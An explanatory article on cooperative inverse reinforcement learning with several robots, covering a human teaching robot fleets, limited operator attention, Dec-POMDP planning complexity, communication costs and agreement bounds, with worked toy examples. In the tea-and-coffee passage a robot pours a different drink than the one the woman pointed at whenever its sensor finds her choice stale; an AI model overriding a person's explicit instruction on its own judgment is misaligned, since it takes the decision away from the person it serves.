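The office-supplies game shows how the human's behaviour changes when more robots learn from her. Let n identical robots watch her make two items, after which each makes its own batch. The rewards are unchanged, so every robot's best batch is the same and the batches simply add up. The totals below extend the calculation for one robot and are derivations:

- two paperclips, then ninety more from each robot: (2 + 90n)θ
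- one of each, then fifty of each from each robot: 1 + 50n
- two staples, then ninety more from each robot: (2 + 90n)(1−θ)

Making only paperclips is better than the mixed option when θ is above

(1 + 50n) / (2 + 90n).

With one robot this is 51/92, as before. As n grows, the 1 and the 2 matter less, and the threshold approaches 50/90 = 5/9. By symmetry, the lower threshold falls from 41/92 towards 4/9.

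The limit, 5/9, is the value of θ at which a robot that knew θ would switch between a batch of paperclips, worth 90θ, and a mixed batch, worth 50. With very many robots, the human should in effect ignore the value of her own two items and choose whichever action leads the robots to the right batch.

When θ = 0.555, she loses 0.11 in the first round by making one of each, because two paperclips would have earned 1.11 instead of 1. But her choice also leads each robot to produce a mixed batch worth 50 instead of ninety paperclips worth 49.95, a gain of 0.05. She takes the loss only once, and every robot that learns from her action adds to the gain. With one or two robots, the total gain is still smaller than her loss. With three it is 0.15, so she should teach.

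| Robots | Upper threshold | Share of θ values where she makes one of each | Average gain over a literal human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5543 | 10.9% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5549 | 11.0% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.5554 | 11.1% | 2.77 |
| 100 | 0.5555 | 11.1% | 27.8 |

The thresholds barely move because, even with one robot, her two items are worth little compared with the robot's ninety. If she could make 40 items of one kind, or 20 of each, the upper threshold would rise from 0.538 with one robot to 0.553 with ten. The last column grows almost in proportion to the number of robots, while her own average loss in the first round never exceeds about 0.006. These results assume that every robot sees what she makes and that she wants as many paperclips and staples as the robots can produce.

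### The SCHooL project

The Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL) project at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to extend CIRL to groups like these. It ran from September 2017 to August 2021. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists its funding as $1,374,893. Three of its four leaders, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, had co-written the original CIRL paper.

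*SCHooL*, a poster by Goldberg, Abbeel and colleagues, lists four objectives for the project. The first was a theory of inverse reinforcement learning for many humans and robots in different places. The others were to learn representations of scenes and rewards that robots could share, to break long tasks into parts, and to let robots share models of their own abilities and of what people intend. The team's practical test was clearing clutter from surfaces in homes, shops and warehouses.

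The poster describes CIRL as an n-player cooperative game in which only the humans observe the reward parameters. The robots learn these parameters by asking the humans questions and watching what other robots do. We can derive that robots that pool their observations would gain nothing from watching each other, because each can already predict what the others will do. The SCHooL game therefore makes most sense for robots that have seen different things.

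The poster gives no theorem or algorithm for this game. The slides for a talk on the project, *Scalable Collaborative Human–Robot Learning (SCHooL)*, define CIRL with two players and list extending the framework as an objective, but they deal mostly with recognizing and grasping objects. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which the same grant supported, also has one human and one robot. The project produced more than 30 papers. The poster lists a selection, whose subjects include surgical videos, navigation, feedback to human teachers and home automation. None of the listed titles suggests a solution to the n-player game. The listed paper that deals most directly with several robots is about a practical limit that the game doesn't include.

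### One person's attention

A fully informed human is assumed to see the whole state, however many robots it contains, but a real person can't watch twelve robots closely at once. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) studied an operator who can take over one robot at a time while the rest run on their own. Their system learns from her choices when there are few enough robots for her to watch, then chooses for her when there are many.

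It gives each robot i a score φᵢ that depends on that robot's state, and assumes that the operator chooses it with probability

e^φᵢ / (e^φ₁ + … + e^φₙ).

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, she chooses the first about 61 per cent of the time and the second about 22 per cent. A neural network learns the scores from her choices. The model compares robots with each other, so it doesn't assume that a robot she passed over was doing well, because she may have wanted to help it but found that another needed help more.

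The researchers first tested this with a simulated operator in a video game, where robots had to reach a goal through three rooms of hazards and health packs. They trained the model on choices among four robots and tested it with twelve. Its top choice matched the simulated operator's 79 per cent of the time. A simpler model, which learned only to distinguish states where the operator intervened from those where it didn't, matched 32 per cent of the time.

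Twelve people then managed twelve robots each, with and without the system. The robots earned significantly more total reward with the system. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the ease of guiding the robots at 4.5 with the system and 2.9 without it. They also felt more successful with it, but this difference was no longer significant once they had seen their scores. The system switched participants to a new robot automatically, because people in a pilot study had found highlighted suggestions confusing.

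The researchers also used the operators' actions to retrain the policy that all the robots follow when nobody controls them. This step would let the whole fleet learn from one intervention, as in the office-supplies game, but it brought no significant improvement in the user study. In an even smaller demonstration with real robots, one of the researchers drove as many as three of them around a lab and again did better with the system than without it.

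The robots in *Scaled Autonomy* imitate the operator and don't act on a belief about what she wants, so it is not a CIRL game. The model also assumes that each robot's score is independent of the others. The paper still shows why pooled robots need to allow for limited attention when they interpret silence. Suppose each of twelve robots has a 50 per cent chance of doing something the human dislikes, and she corrects any mistake she sees. If she sees everything, a robot she doesn't correct must be doing well. If she watches one robot at random and the robots don't know which, a robot she doesn't correct has only a 52 per cent chance of doing well, up from 50 per cent (a derivation).

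Recent work has not settled how one person should direct such a group. *AssistanceZero*, Lazarski and Fisac, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues all consider a single assistant. *HECTOR* (2026), which is about supervising fleets of robots, finds that many existing systems give operators little chance to check or change a plan while it runs. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that work together, describes a partly built framework in which a correction to one robot also updates the others' models.

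The survey also warns that robots with a shared understanding can spread incorrect assumptions. In the office-supplies game, suppose θ is 0.9 and the human makes two staples by mistake. A single robot then makes ninety staples worth 9 instead of ninety paperclips worth 81, so ten robots that pool what they see lose 720 in total (a derivation). A robot that missed her mistake would lose less, since a mixed batch is worth 50.

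## Several robots that see different things

Robots that can't share everything they see end up with different beliefs about what the human wants. Each must act without knowing exactly what the others know. As a result, the team can lose reward even if every robot reasons perfectly. The best joint policy also becomes much harder to find.

### One robot sees and the other doesn't

In the original office-supplies game, everyone can see the stock of paperclips and staples. Suppose there are two robots, and the second works in another building where it can't see the stock or the human. It knows only the prior and the agreed plan. All the figures for this two-robot version are derived from the original rewards.

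The human follows the pedagogic rule, with its thresholds at 41/92 and 51/92. The first robot sees her choice and makes more of the same. Its average reward is

2 × ∫ 90θ dθ from 51/92 to 1, plus 50 × 10/92 ≈ 67.8.

The second robot still has the uniform prior, so it makes the mixed batch and earns 50. If the first robot relayed what it saw, the second would also average 67.8, so the message is worth about 17.8.

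The human has no reason to change her rule, because the second robot adds 50 whatever she does. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the second robot is watching, she should act as though one and a half robots were learning from her. Putting n = 1.5 into the formula for pooled robots gives an upper threshold of 76/137, or about 0.555.

Economists studied similar problems long before CIRL, in the theory of teams. Early texts include Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) builds on that theory and defines a team as a group of agents with a common goal and no private ones. The agents may still have different information, and an information structure specifies what each observes before deciding.

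Groves and Radner (1972) modelled an enterprise whose managers share scarce resources. They worked out the decision rules that maximize expected total output under several kinds of communication, including messages about prices and demand. On a similar measure, the human and her two robots average 119.27 without the message and 137.05 with it. Groves noted that in a real organization, employees far down the hierarchy may also pursue their own objectives. The robots have no separate objectives, so the whole difference between the two averages comes from missing information.

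### Learning from another robot's output

Now suppose the second robot starts after the first has finished and can see the first robot's batch, but still can't see what the human made. The first robot makes ninety paperclips only if she made two paperclips, and each of its other two batches also follows from only one choice. The second robot can therefore work out what she did, and it averages 67.8 without receiving a message.

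Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, use the term indirect communication for cases where one agent's action affects what another observes and the observation serves as a message. To interpret the message, the second robot has to know the first robot's policy. If the first robot's machine could only make paperclips, the second robot would learn nothing from seeing it make them.

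A robot may also have reason to choose an action for what it signals. For example, the household's cooking robot learns at dinner whether the woman likes coriander. Before dinner, she was equally likely to like or dislike it. The robot can leave the spare coriander on the counter, which doesn't change the reward, or throw it away, which lowers the reward by 1. The shopping robot then looks at the counter and goes out to buy a herb. The right herb adds 10 to the reward and the wrong one adds nothing.

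If the cooking robot considers only its own work, it always leaves the coriander alone, so the shopping robot has to guess and the average is 5. If the cooking robot instead throws the coriander away whenever the woman dislikes it, the shopping robot always buys the right herb and the average is 9.5 (a derivation). The cooking robot is then teaching the shopping robot, much as a pedagogic human teaches a robot. Throwing the coriander away when she likes it would work equally well as a signal, so the robots need to agree beforehand on what throwing it away means.

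### Beliefs about beliefs

When several robots see different things, the human has to track a separate belief for each of them. If she can't tell which robots were looking when she made a gesture, she also needs to consider several possible beliefs for each robot.

The robots have to reason about each other too. Suppose a woman points to where she wants a heavy table. Robot A always sees her, but robot B has only a 20 per cent chance of seeing her, and A can't tell whether it did. The room is too large for B to guess the place. If both robots lift, they move the table and get a reward of 10. If only one lifts, it scratches the floor, for a reward of −4.

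A knows exactly what the woman wants. But if A lifts the table, its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2, so it should stay still. B can work this out, so it should stay still even when it has seen the woman. By this derivation, one time in five both robots know where the table should go and neither moves it, because A doesn't know that B knows.

A short message from B would be enough, even if it didn't always arrive. Suppose B sends "I saw her" and A lifts if the message arrives, which happens 90 per cent of the time. B should then lift too, even though it never finds out whether A received the message, because its expected reward from lifting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6.

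A robot's belief about θ therefore no longer contains everything it needs from its history. Robot A might have seen the woman point while robot B was beside it, or while B was in the next room. A has the same belief about her wishes either way, but it should lift only if B was beside it.

The coordinator's hidden state must therefore include each robot's private history, as in a general Dec-POMDP. If each robot receives one of three possible signals per round, it has 59,049 possible histories after ten rounds, and two robots have about 3.5 billion possible pairs of histories.

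### Why planning becomes so hard

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP with a limited number of rounds is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

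The theorem is about deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every Dec-POMDP. Bernstein and colleagues expect that any exact algorithm will need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exact algorithms for a POMDP need only exponential time.

The second exponential comes from the number of policies, since a policy assigns an action to each possible history. A robot that has received three signals, each with three possible values, could have any of 27 histories. If it has three actions, there are 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, ways to assign an action to each history. A fourth signal raises the number to 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸. A planner also has to consider each of these policies in combination with each of the other robot's.

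To prove the theorem, Bernstein and colleagues turned a puzzle about tiles into a game for two agents. The puzzle gives some types of tile and rules about which types may be next to each other, and asks whether a grid of a given size has a valid tiling. The game goes as follows:

1. Coin flips pick two squares of the grid. Each agent learns the position of only one of them.
2. Each agent names a tile for its square.
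3. The team loses 1 if the two answers break a rule. For example, they may be different tiles for the same square, or tiles for neighbouring squares that don't fit together. Otherwise it loses nothing.

The agents are certain to avoid a loss only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding out whether such a joint policy exists therefore means solving the puzzle. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the coin flips take 40 rounds, but each agent's policy has to cover more than a million squares. An agent that saw both squares would only need to pick two tiles that fit together.

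A fully informed human doesn't remove this difficulty. In a second proof, Bernstein and colleagues add a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, so it can't influence anything, and the problem remains NEXP-complete. A human who knows everything but can't signal is equivalent to this third agent. From this we can derive that a CIRL game with two robots and private observations can be this hard even if θ has only one possible value.

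### What the bound means for a particular team

The theorem describes how hard planning becomes in the worst case as Dec-POMDPs grow, so planning for a particular team can still be easy. For example, the two-robot office-supplies game is a Dec-POMDP with three players, and a few lines of arithmetic yield good policies for it.

Goldman and Zilberstein identified several easier classes. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Neither can see the other, and neither affects how the other moves or what it observes. Each knows its own position, so together they know the whole state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that a robot in such a team needs to remember only its current position and the time. This makes the problem NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If there is only one meeting point and every move carries the same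 penalty, each robot can plan its own quickest route, which takes polynomial time.

CIRL games rarely fit these classes while the human is still teaching. Her actions affect what several robots observe, so their observations aren't independent (a derivation). The classes are more useful after the teaching, when the robots have the same belief about θ and work on separate jobs.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always avoid the worst case either. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that approximating the optimal solution can be just as hard as finding it.

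The bound also doesn't measure how much reward a team loses because its members see different things. In some teams the loss is zero. Suppose a woman asks two robots to change the temperature of a room by θ, and each robot controls one radiator. The penalty is the squared difference between θ and the total change. The requested change θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each robot hears it with an independent error of variance 1.

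If the robots pooled their observations, y₁ and y₂, the best total change would be (y₁ + y₂)/3, with an average penalty of 1/3. They can produce the same change without exchanging messages if each contributes a third of its own observation (a derivation), but they have to plan this together. If each robot instead used its own best estimate of θ, y/2, and supplied half of that, the average penalty would be 0.375.

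*Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes an early result by Radner that covers this case. When the uncertain quantities are normally distributed and the cost is quadratic, there is an optimal policy in which each agent's action is a linear function of what that agent observed. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that team problems in general are NP-hard, even when each agent acts only once.

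### Free communication

The simplest remedy is to let the robots share everything they see. Pynadath and Tambe prove that this is the best policy when messages are instant and reliable and carry no penalty. Robots that share everything can work out what each of them would have said under any other scheme, including one in which robots sometimes stay silent or lie. They can then act as that scheme prescribes, so they can always do at least as well.

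The team then acts as a single decision-maker that controls every member. Pynadath and Tambe show how much easier this makes planning. The table combines their results with those from Bernstein and colleagues and from Goldman and Zilberstein. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

| What the team observes | No communication | Free communication |
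|---|---|---|
| Each member sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Members see the whole state only between them | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Part of the state is hidden from everyone | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. Free communication restores one, but in a CIRL game only the robots can talk freely. If the human could too, she would state θ and nobody would need to infer it. For any given human policy, the robots still do best by sharing everything with each other. They become the pooled robots of the previous section as long as the human can also see what they share (a derivation).

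### Messages that cost something

Messages may use bandwidth or battery power, or reveal information to outsiders. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore add a penalty for each message to the Dec-POMDP. Every agent needs one policy for acting and another for communicating, and a planner has to choose them together. In the worst case, this planning problem is as hard as planning without communication, because the penalty may be so large that the agents should never send messages.

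Silence can carry information without reducing the shared reward. Suppose the first robot in the office-supplies game can send the second a message, which reduces the reward by 10. The human keeps her rule, and the robots agree beforehand on what silence means. The table shows derived gains relative to a second robot that never hears anything.

| When the first robot sends a message | What silence means | Average gain after costs |
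|---|---|---|
| Always | It is never silent | 7.8 |
| She made two of the same item | She made one of each | 8.9 |
| She made two paperclips or one of each | She made two staples | 12.2 |
| She made two paperclips | She made anything else | 12.8 |

Under the last plan, the second robot makes ninety staples whenever it hears nothing. This is sometimes the wrong batch, but the robots gain more from sending fewer messages than they lose from these mistakes. The plan would still be worthwhile if sending a message reduced the reward by 30, although the relayed information is worth only 17.8 on average. This is because the first robot sends a message less than half the time, and its silence is informative the rest of the time.

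The disadvantage is that the second robot can't tell deliberate silence from a lost message. If the human made two paperclips and the message gets lost, the second robot makes ninety staples and loses about 50 on average. Under the plan in which silence means the human made one of each, it would lose only about 20.

Goldman and Zilberstein also asked what the messages should contain. If every message carries the same penalty and the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, an agent never needs to send anything except its latest observation. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, an agent may do better to send only part of an observation, such as one coordinate of its position.

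Many practical systems have used general rules instead of calculating when a message is worth sending. Under joint intentions theory, for example, teammates should make sure they all hold certain beliefs at key moments. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the theory ignores the cost of the communication this requires. They also found that STEAM, a system that does take this cost into account, tends to send unnecessary messages in a significant range of settings.

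### Messages that arrive late

Both pairs of researchers assume that messages arrive without delay. A delayed message is worth less, but it still limits how much the coordinator has to track. Suppose the second robot makes ten batches and the first robot's message arrives after the third. The second robot earns an extra 17.8 on each of the remaining seven batches, or about 124 in total, compared with 178 if the message had arrived before the first batch.

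If robots share every observation two rounds late, each robot's private information is only its last two signals. With three possible signals per round, there are 3² = 9 possibilities for each robot and 81 for a pair of robots, even after a hundred rounds. This holds only if the human also receives the shared observations. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the delay, so a ten-round delay gives the same 3.5 billion pairs as before (again a derivation).

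### Training together and acting separately

Designers can also let the robots share information only during training. A common method trains the robots' policies with the help of a critic, a neural network that estimates how well the team is doing. The critic has access to all the information, but each policy uses only what its own robot observes. The designers remove the critic after training.

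This can help robots find useful signals, such as the cooking robot's habit of throwing coriander away, but it can't provide information that they lack when they act. In the office-supplies game, the second robot can't average more than 50, however much it trains, if it receives no message and can't see the first robot's output. The method also requires someone to train the robots together, which is impossible when different companies design them separately.

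Suresh, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a central critic to learn a team's reward from demonstrations. One network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the team's own attempts. The method turns the discriminator's output into a reward that is higher the more an attempt resembles a demonstration. The agents then learn policies that earn that reward, and the cycle repeats. The method also lets agents join a task partway through.

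The researchers tested this in a simulated town with a large, a medium and a small fire. Firefighters could put out fires or call for help, but each extra firefighter added a penalty. With two agents, the team that called in members when it needed them earned an average reward of 32.22, compared with 30.37 for a team that was complete from the start. With three agents, the figures were 37.86 and 35.73. Both teams trained centrally and acted separately, so the improvement of about 6 per cent comes from calling helpers later and isn't evidence that central training works better than other methods. Each firefighter could also see where all the fires were and how strong they were, so the members' information differed much less than in the office-supplies example.

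No human in this work holds the reward as CIRL requires. The demonstrations for the fire task came from a simulation based on human preferences. In a second task, a person and a robot assemble a table. The robot can position parts alone but needs the person's help with the screws. The system learns the reward from earlier recordings, so the person is a teammate with no private θ to teach during the task.

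*Before We Act* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is about predicting what a teammate will do. Suppose two robots are carrying an object, and one is about to turn while the other is still adjusting its grip. Whether the first robot should turn or wait depends on how the second will respond. The paper's system, CARE, learns a "team-response belief", a probability distribution over how much the teammates' reactions to an action will help or harm the team.

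To train it, the researchers run the same situation twice. In one run, the teammates react to the robot's new action. In the other, they repeat the commands they would have given if the robot had followed its original plan. Suppose waiting lowers the team's score by 1 when the partner repeats its old commands, but raises it by 3 when the partner can use the time to improve its grip. The partner's response is then worth 4, the difference between the two results. After training, each robot estimates such values from its own camera images, joint positions, past actions and instructions. It changes its plan only if a cautious estimate of the total benefit is high enough.

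CARE succeeded in an average of 85.83 per cent of attempts on six simulated tasks from the RoboFactory benchmark, compared with 72.50 per cent for the next best method. On four harder tasks from the MARS Control Track, it averaged 35.00 per cent, compared with 22.50 per cent for the next best method. Results varied widely between tasks. CARE succeeded every time when four robots had to take a photograph together, while no other method exceeded 65 per cent. But it put food in a pot only 65 per cent of the time, while a simpler imitation method always succeeded. Most of its lead on the MARS tasks came from a single task, hitting a cube, in which it succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

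Li and colleagues don't include a human who knows the reward either. Every robot receives the task as an instruction, and the researchers define the team's score in advance. In a CIRL game, the score would depend on the reward parameter θ, so each robot would have to average its predictions over its beliefs about θ, and its teammates would do the same with different beliefs (a derivation).

CARE also reasons about teammates only one level deep. During training, a robot's teammates follow the original policy, but in use they can change their plans too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can reinforce or counteract each other, and that CARE doesn't look for mutually consistent decisions. Two robots could therefore both stand still, each waiting for the other to finish its grip.

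## A human who knows a fixed part of the reward

So far, the human has mostly known exactly what she wanted. Now suppose that at the start she receives only a signal y about the reward parameter θ, and she learns nothing more about θ later. For example, she might know that she prefers tea to coffee, but not by how much.

### Putting y in place of θ

This is an ordinary CIRL game in which y takes the place of θ. The new reward is the average of the old one over the values of θ that her signal leaves open:

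R̃(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; y) = E[R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | y]

The argument is a derivation and needs three conditions:

- Neither player observes the rewards during play.
- The transitions T don't depend on θ.
- The robot knows nothing about θ beyond the prior and what it infers from the human.

It then goes as follows:

1. Take any joint policy. The human's actions depend on y and on what both players have seen. The robot's actions depend only on what both have seen.
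2. Under the three conditions, θ can influence play only through y. For anyone who knows y, the states and actions so far add nothing about θ. (If the starting state is itself a clue to θ, it counts as part of y.)
3. The expected reward at each step, given y and the history, is therefore R̃.
4. Every joint policy earns the same expected total in both games, so the same policies are optimal in both.

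Under the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the coordinator now has |S|·|Y| hidden states, where Y is the set of possible signals. This can make planning easier. If there are four recipes and the human knows only whether she wants something hot or cold, there are two possible signals. With three actions, that leaves 3² = 9 decision rules instead of 3⁴ = 81.

The modified Bellman update works too, because the human knows y and how the robot will respond. It also gives the right value for the woman who couldn't tell whether she would enjoy soup or stew. Her signal has only one possible value, both meals have an expected reward of 1/2, and the update gives her plan a value of 1/2 instead of 1.

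The first two conditions rule out other ways of learning about θ. In the office-supplies game, two paperclips earn 2θ, so a human who saw that reward would gain information during play and know θ exactly by the second round. If customers bought more of whichever item θ favoured, both players could learn about θ from the stock.

### Knowing only which item is worth more

Suppose the human in the office-supplies game knows only whether θ is above 1/2. If it is, the mean of θ is 3/4, so on average a paperclip is worth 3/4 to her and a staple 1/4. Two paperclips followed by ninety more are worth 92 × 3/4 = 69, compared with 51 for the mixed option. So she makes two paperclips, or two staples if θ is below 1/2, and never one of each.

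The robot's batch is then worth 67.5 on average, less than half a per cent below the 67.8 average with a fully informed, pedagogic human. A literal human who knows θ exactly makes the same choices as this partially informed one, and both pairs average 69 in total, so in this game knowing the exact value of θ helps only a human who uses it to teach.

The point at which her signal divides the range matters more. Suppose she knows only whether θ is above 0.8. If it is, the robot makes ninety paperclips, worth 81 on average. If it isn't, which happens 80 per cent of the time, θ has a mean of 0.4 and the robot makes ninety staples, worth 54 on average. Overall, the robot averages 59.4. Each signal is a single yes-or-no answer, but dividing the range at 1/2 adds 17.5 to the 50 the robot would earn without a signal, while dividing it at 0.8 adds only 9.4.

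The robot also needs to know how much the human knows. A human with no signal expects to earn 1 from any of her three options, so she may choose to make two paperclips arbitrarily. A robot that believes she is fully informed will then make ninety paperclips, which are worth 45 on average. The mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot would have done better to ignore her (again a derivation).

### When the robot knows the missing part

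The third condition fails if the robot has information of its own. Suppose there is a pot of tea and a pot of coffee, and a woman is equally likely to prefer either drink. She knows which one she prefers but not whether the pots are fresh. The robot has a sensor that detects whether each pot is fresh. Both pots are fresh with probability 1/2, only the tea is stale with probability 1/4, and only the coffee is stale with probability 1/4. A fresh drink is worth 10 if it is the one she prefers and 4 if it is the other, and a stale drink is worth 0. She points at a pot, and then the robot pours.

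| What the robot goes by | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice alone | 10 × 3/4 | 7.5 |
| Its own knowledge alone | (10 + 4)/2 | 7 |
| Both | 10 × 3/4 + 4 × 1/4 | 8.5 |

A robot that uses only its own knowledge never pours a stale drink, but it pours her favourite only half the time. A robot that also uses her gesture pours her favourite if it is fresh and the other drink if it isn't. One gesture is enough, and she doesn't need to find out which pot is stale.

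One time in four, the robot pours something other than what she pointed at. That is easy to accept when the sensor is reliable and only a drink is at stake, but overriding an instruction to stop is more serious.

Averaging the reward over her signal, as before, would make her favourite worth 7.5 and the other drink 3. The best policy with those averaged rewards always pours her favourite. It earns 1 less than the pair can achieve, because the average leaves out what the robot knows.

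### Private signals on both sides

The coordinator can still plan for both players. Let yᴴ be the human's signal and yᴿ the robot's. If both signals are fixed and both players see every state and action, the hidden state is (s, yᴴ, yᴿ), and the reward is an average over whatever neither player knows. The coordinator's POMDP therefore has |S|·|Yᴴ|·|Yᴿ| hidden states (a derivation). With two possible preferences and three possible conditions of the pots, there are six pairs of signals to track. This number stays the same even if the woman and the robot share a hundred drinks from the same pots, because each player receives only one private observation.

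Choosing the decision rules is harder than before. The robot now needs a rule instead of an action, such as "pour what she points at unless it is stale". The modified Bellman update also stops working, because the human can't tell all the hidden values apart. If the woman pours her own drink, the update would choose the best drink for each of the six pairs of signals and value her choice at 8.5. But she can't see the robot's signal, so she averages 7.5.

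Averaging over the robot's signal doesn't restore the shortcut. Suppose the coffee is certainly fresh, the tea is stale with probability p, and she prefers tea. Tea is worth 10(1−p) to her and coffee is worth 4, so she should pour tea only if p is below 0.6. The update saved so much work because, for a fixed robot plan, the human's best action for each θ was the same at every belief. Here her best action changes with p, and p changes whenever the robot's behaviour reveals something about the pots. A planner can still find her best action at a given belief, but it has to repeat the calculation for other beliefs.

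The number of joint rules grows quickly as more players receive signals. Suppose a human and two robots each have three actions and four possible signals. Each player has 3⁴ = 81 decision rules, so the coordinator chooses among 81³ = 3¹² = 531,441 joint rules at every step. The table compares this number with those for other arrangements of the same team (all figures are derived).

| What the two robots know | Joint decision rules at each step |
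|---|---|
| Neither has a signal | 729 |
| Each knows only its own signal | 531,441 |
| They share their signals with each other but not with the human | about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| They announce their signals to everyone at the start | 729 |

If the robots share their signals with each other but not with the human, they act as one robot with nine joint actions and 16 possible pairs of signals. That robot has 9¹⁶ possible rules, not counting the human's. Sharing never lowers the reward they can earn, but it gives a planner far more rules to search through. If they also tell the human, the robots have no private information left, so the coordinator compares 729 combinations for whichever pair of signals they announced.

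### When the players can talk first

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related game. Two agents share a reward, and each receives one private observation. They exchange bits, and then a third agent, who has seen only their messages, takes a single action. One example is a physician and a diagnostic model with different evidence about the same patient.

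If one of the informed agents takes the action instead, the shortest conversation that reaches a given reward gets only slightly shorter, by at most log₂ m bits, rounded up, where m is the number of actions. With two drinks, this limit is one bit. If the robot pours, the woman can tell it her preference in one bit. If a visitor pours, the robot needs another bit to tell the visitor which pot to use.

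In such a conversation, each agent could say which action it thinks is best, and both could repeat this until they agree. This works in the drinks example because when the woman says "tea", the robot knows everything it needs to recommend the right pot.

Exchanging recommendations can also fail completely. Suppose two switches control a lamp in a locked attic, and the lamp is on when both switches are in the same position. The woman sees the upstairs switch and the robot sees the downstairs one, and all combinations are equally likely. Reporting correctly whether the lamp is on is worth 10, a wrong report is worth 0, and sending someone to look is worth 6. Each thinks a report has a 50 per cent chance of being right, so both recommend sending someone. They agree at once and earn 6. If either had told the other the position of the switch they saw, they would have earned 10 (a derivation).

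Repeating their recommendations wouldn't help, because "send someone" reveals nothing about a switch. Bedaywi and colleagues call this lasting agreement. They prove that when perfect play needs k bits of conversation, two agents can agree immediately and still earn only 2^(−k/2) of what they could have earned, which is 1/32 for k = 10. In other games, a few well-chosen bits would be enough for a perfect decision, but agents who only exchange recommendations take far longer to reach lasting agreement than they would to state their whole observations.

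Finding the few well-chosen bits is also difficult. If an agent has 100 possible observations and may send one bit, it has 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the observations to 0 or 1. The researchers prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect conversation close to the shortest one. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm's conversations need roughly 2ᵏ/4 bits, or about 256 when k is 10.

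The proof uses the problem of colouring a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Each agent receives a point, and they have to find out whether their points are identical or linked, the only two possibilities. If four colours are enough for the network, one agent can name the colour of its point in two bits, and the other can use a third bit to say whether its own point has that colour. Conversely, any short conversation that always gives the right answer yields a colouring with few colours, which is known to be hard to find. The proof depends on the agents' observations being correlated, and it's unclear whether cases with independent observations, such as the woman's taste and the freshness of the pots, are as hard.

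Accepting a slightly lower reward makes the problem much easier. Bedaywi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that sorts each agent's observations into groups, so the agents only need to tell each other which groups their observations fall into. The length of the conversation depends on the loss they accept and, exponentially, on the length of the shortest conversation, but not on the number of possible observations. These results assume that the agents can talk freely before anyone acts, whereas a human in a CIRL game has to communicate through actions that also earn or lose reward.

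### What agreement costs a larger group

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and AI agents need to reach agreement and when they can do so with realistic computing power. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), sets out the resources required for N agents and M objectives.

Each objective is a function that scores each of a task's D possible states between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own prior over the states and a partition, which groups together the states it can't tell apart. For example, a human who knows only whether θ is above 1/2 has a partition with two groups. The agents know each other's partitions, but not which group another agent has observed. They broadcast their estimates of the scores and rule out states that don't fit the estimates they receive.

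N agents reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement on M objectives when, for every objective, any two agents' estimates are within ε of each other with probability above 1−δ. Suppose the woman, the cooking robot and the lawn robot discuss tonight's meal and the state of the lawn, so M = 2 and N = 3. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, each pair's estimates of how good the meal will be must differ by at most 0.05 with probability above 90 per cent, and so must their estimates for the lawn.

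Unlike CIRL, this framework doesn't assume a common prior. The prior distance ν measures how far apart two agents' initial beliefs are. If the woman thinks the tea is stale with probability 1/4 and the robot thinks 1/2, then ν is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The table gives Nayebi's main results, without constant factors, for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

| Result | What it covers | Cost |
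|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Every method of communication | M N² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower bound | Methods that bring the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors by a set margin | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Lower bound | Methods that first build a common prior in a standard way, with each bit shifting likelihoods by a limited factor | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Upper bound | Nayebi's own method | M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

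The lower bounds are worst-case, meaning that for some objectives and priors the agents can't do better. The factor N² comes from adding up the communication needed by each pair of agents separately. A team in which one agent collects and relays everyone's messages may need less, so it is safer to read N² as Nayebi's claim about a particular construction than as a requirement for every team.

In the method behind the upper bound, the agents pass their current estimates around a network that connects them all. As long as two of them disagree, some agent soon receives an estimate it didn't expect and can rule out more states. After a number of messages proportional to N²D, the agents can construct a common prior for the task. They then follow a method from *The Complexity of Agreement*, a 2005 paper by Scott Aaronson, until their estimates are close enough.

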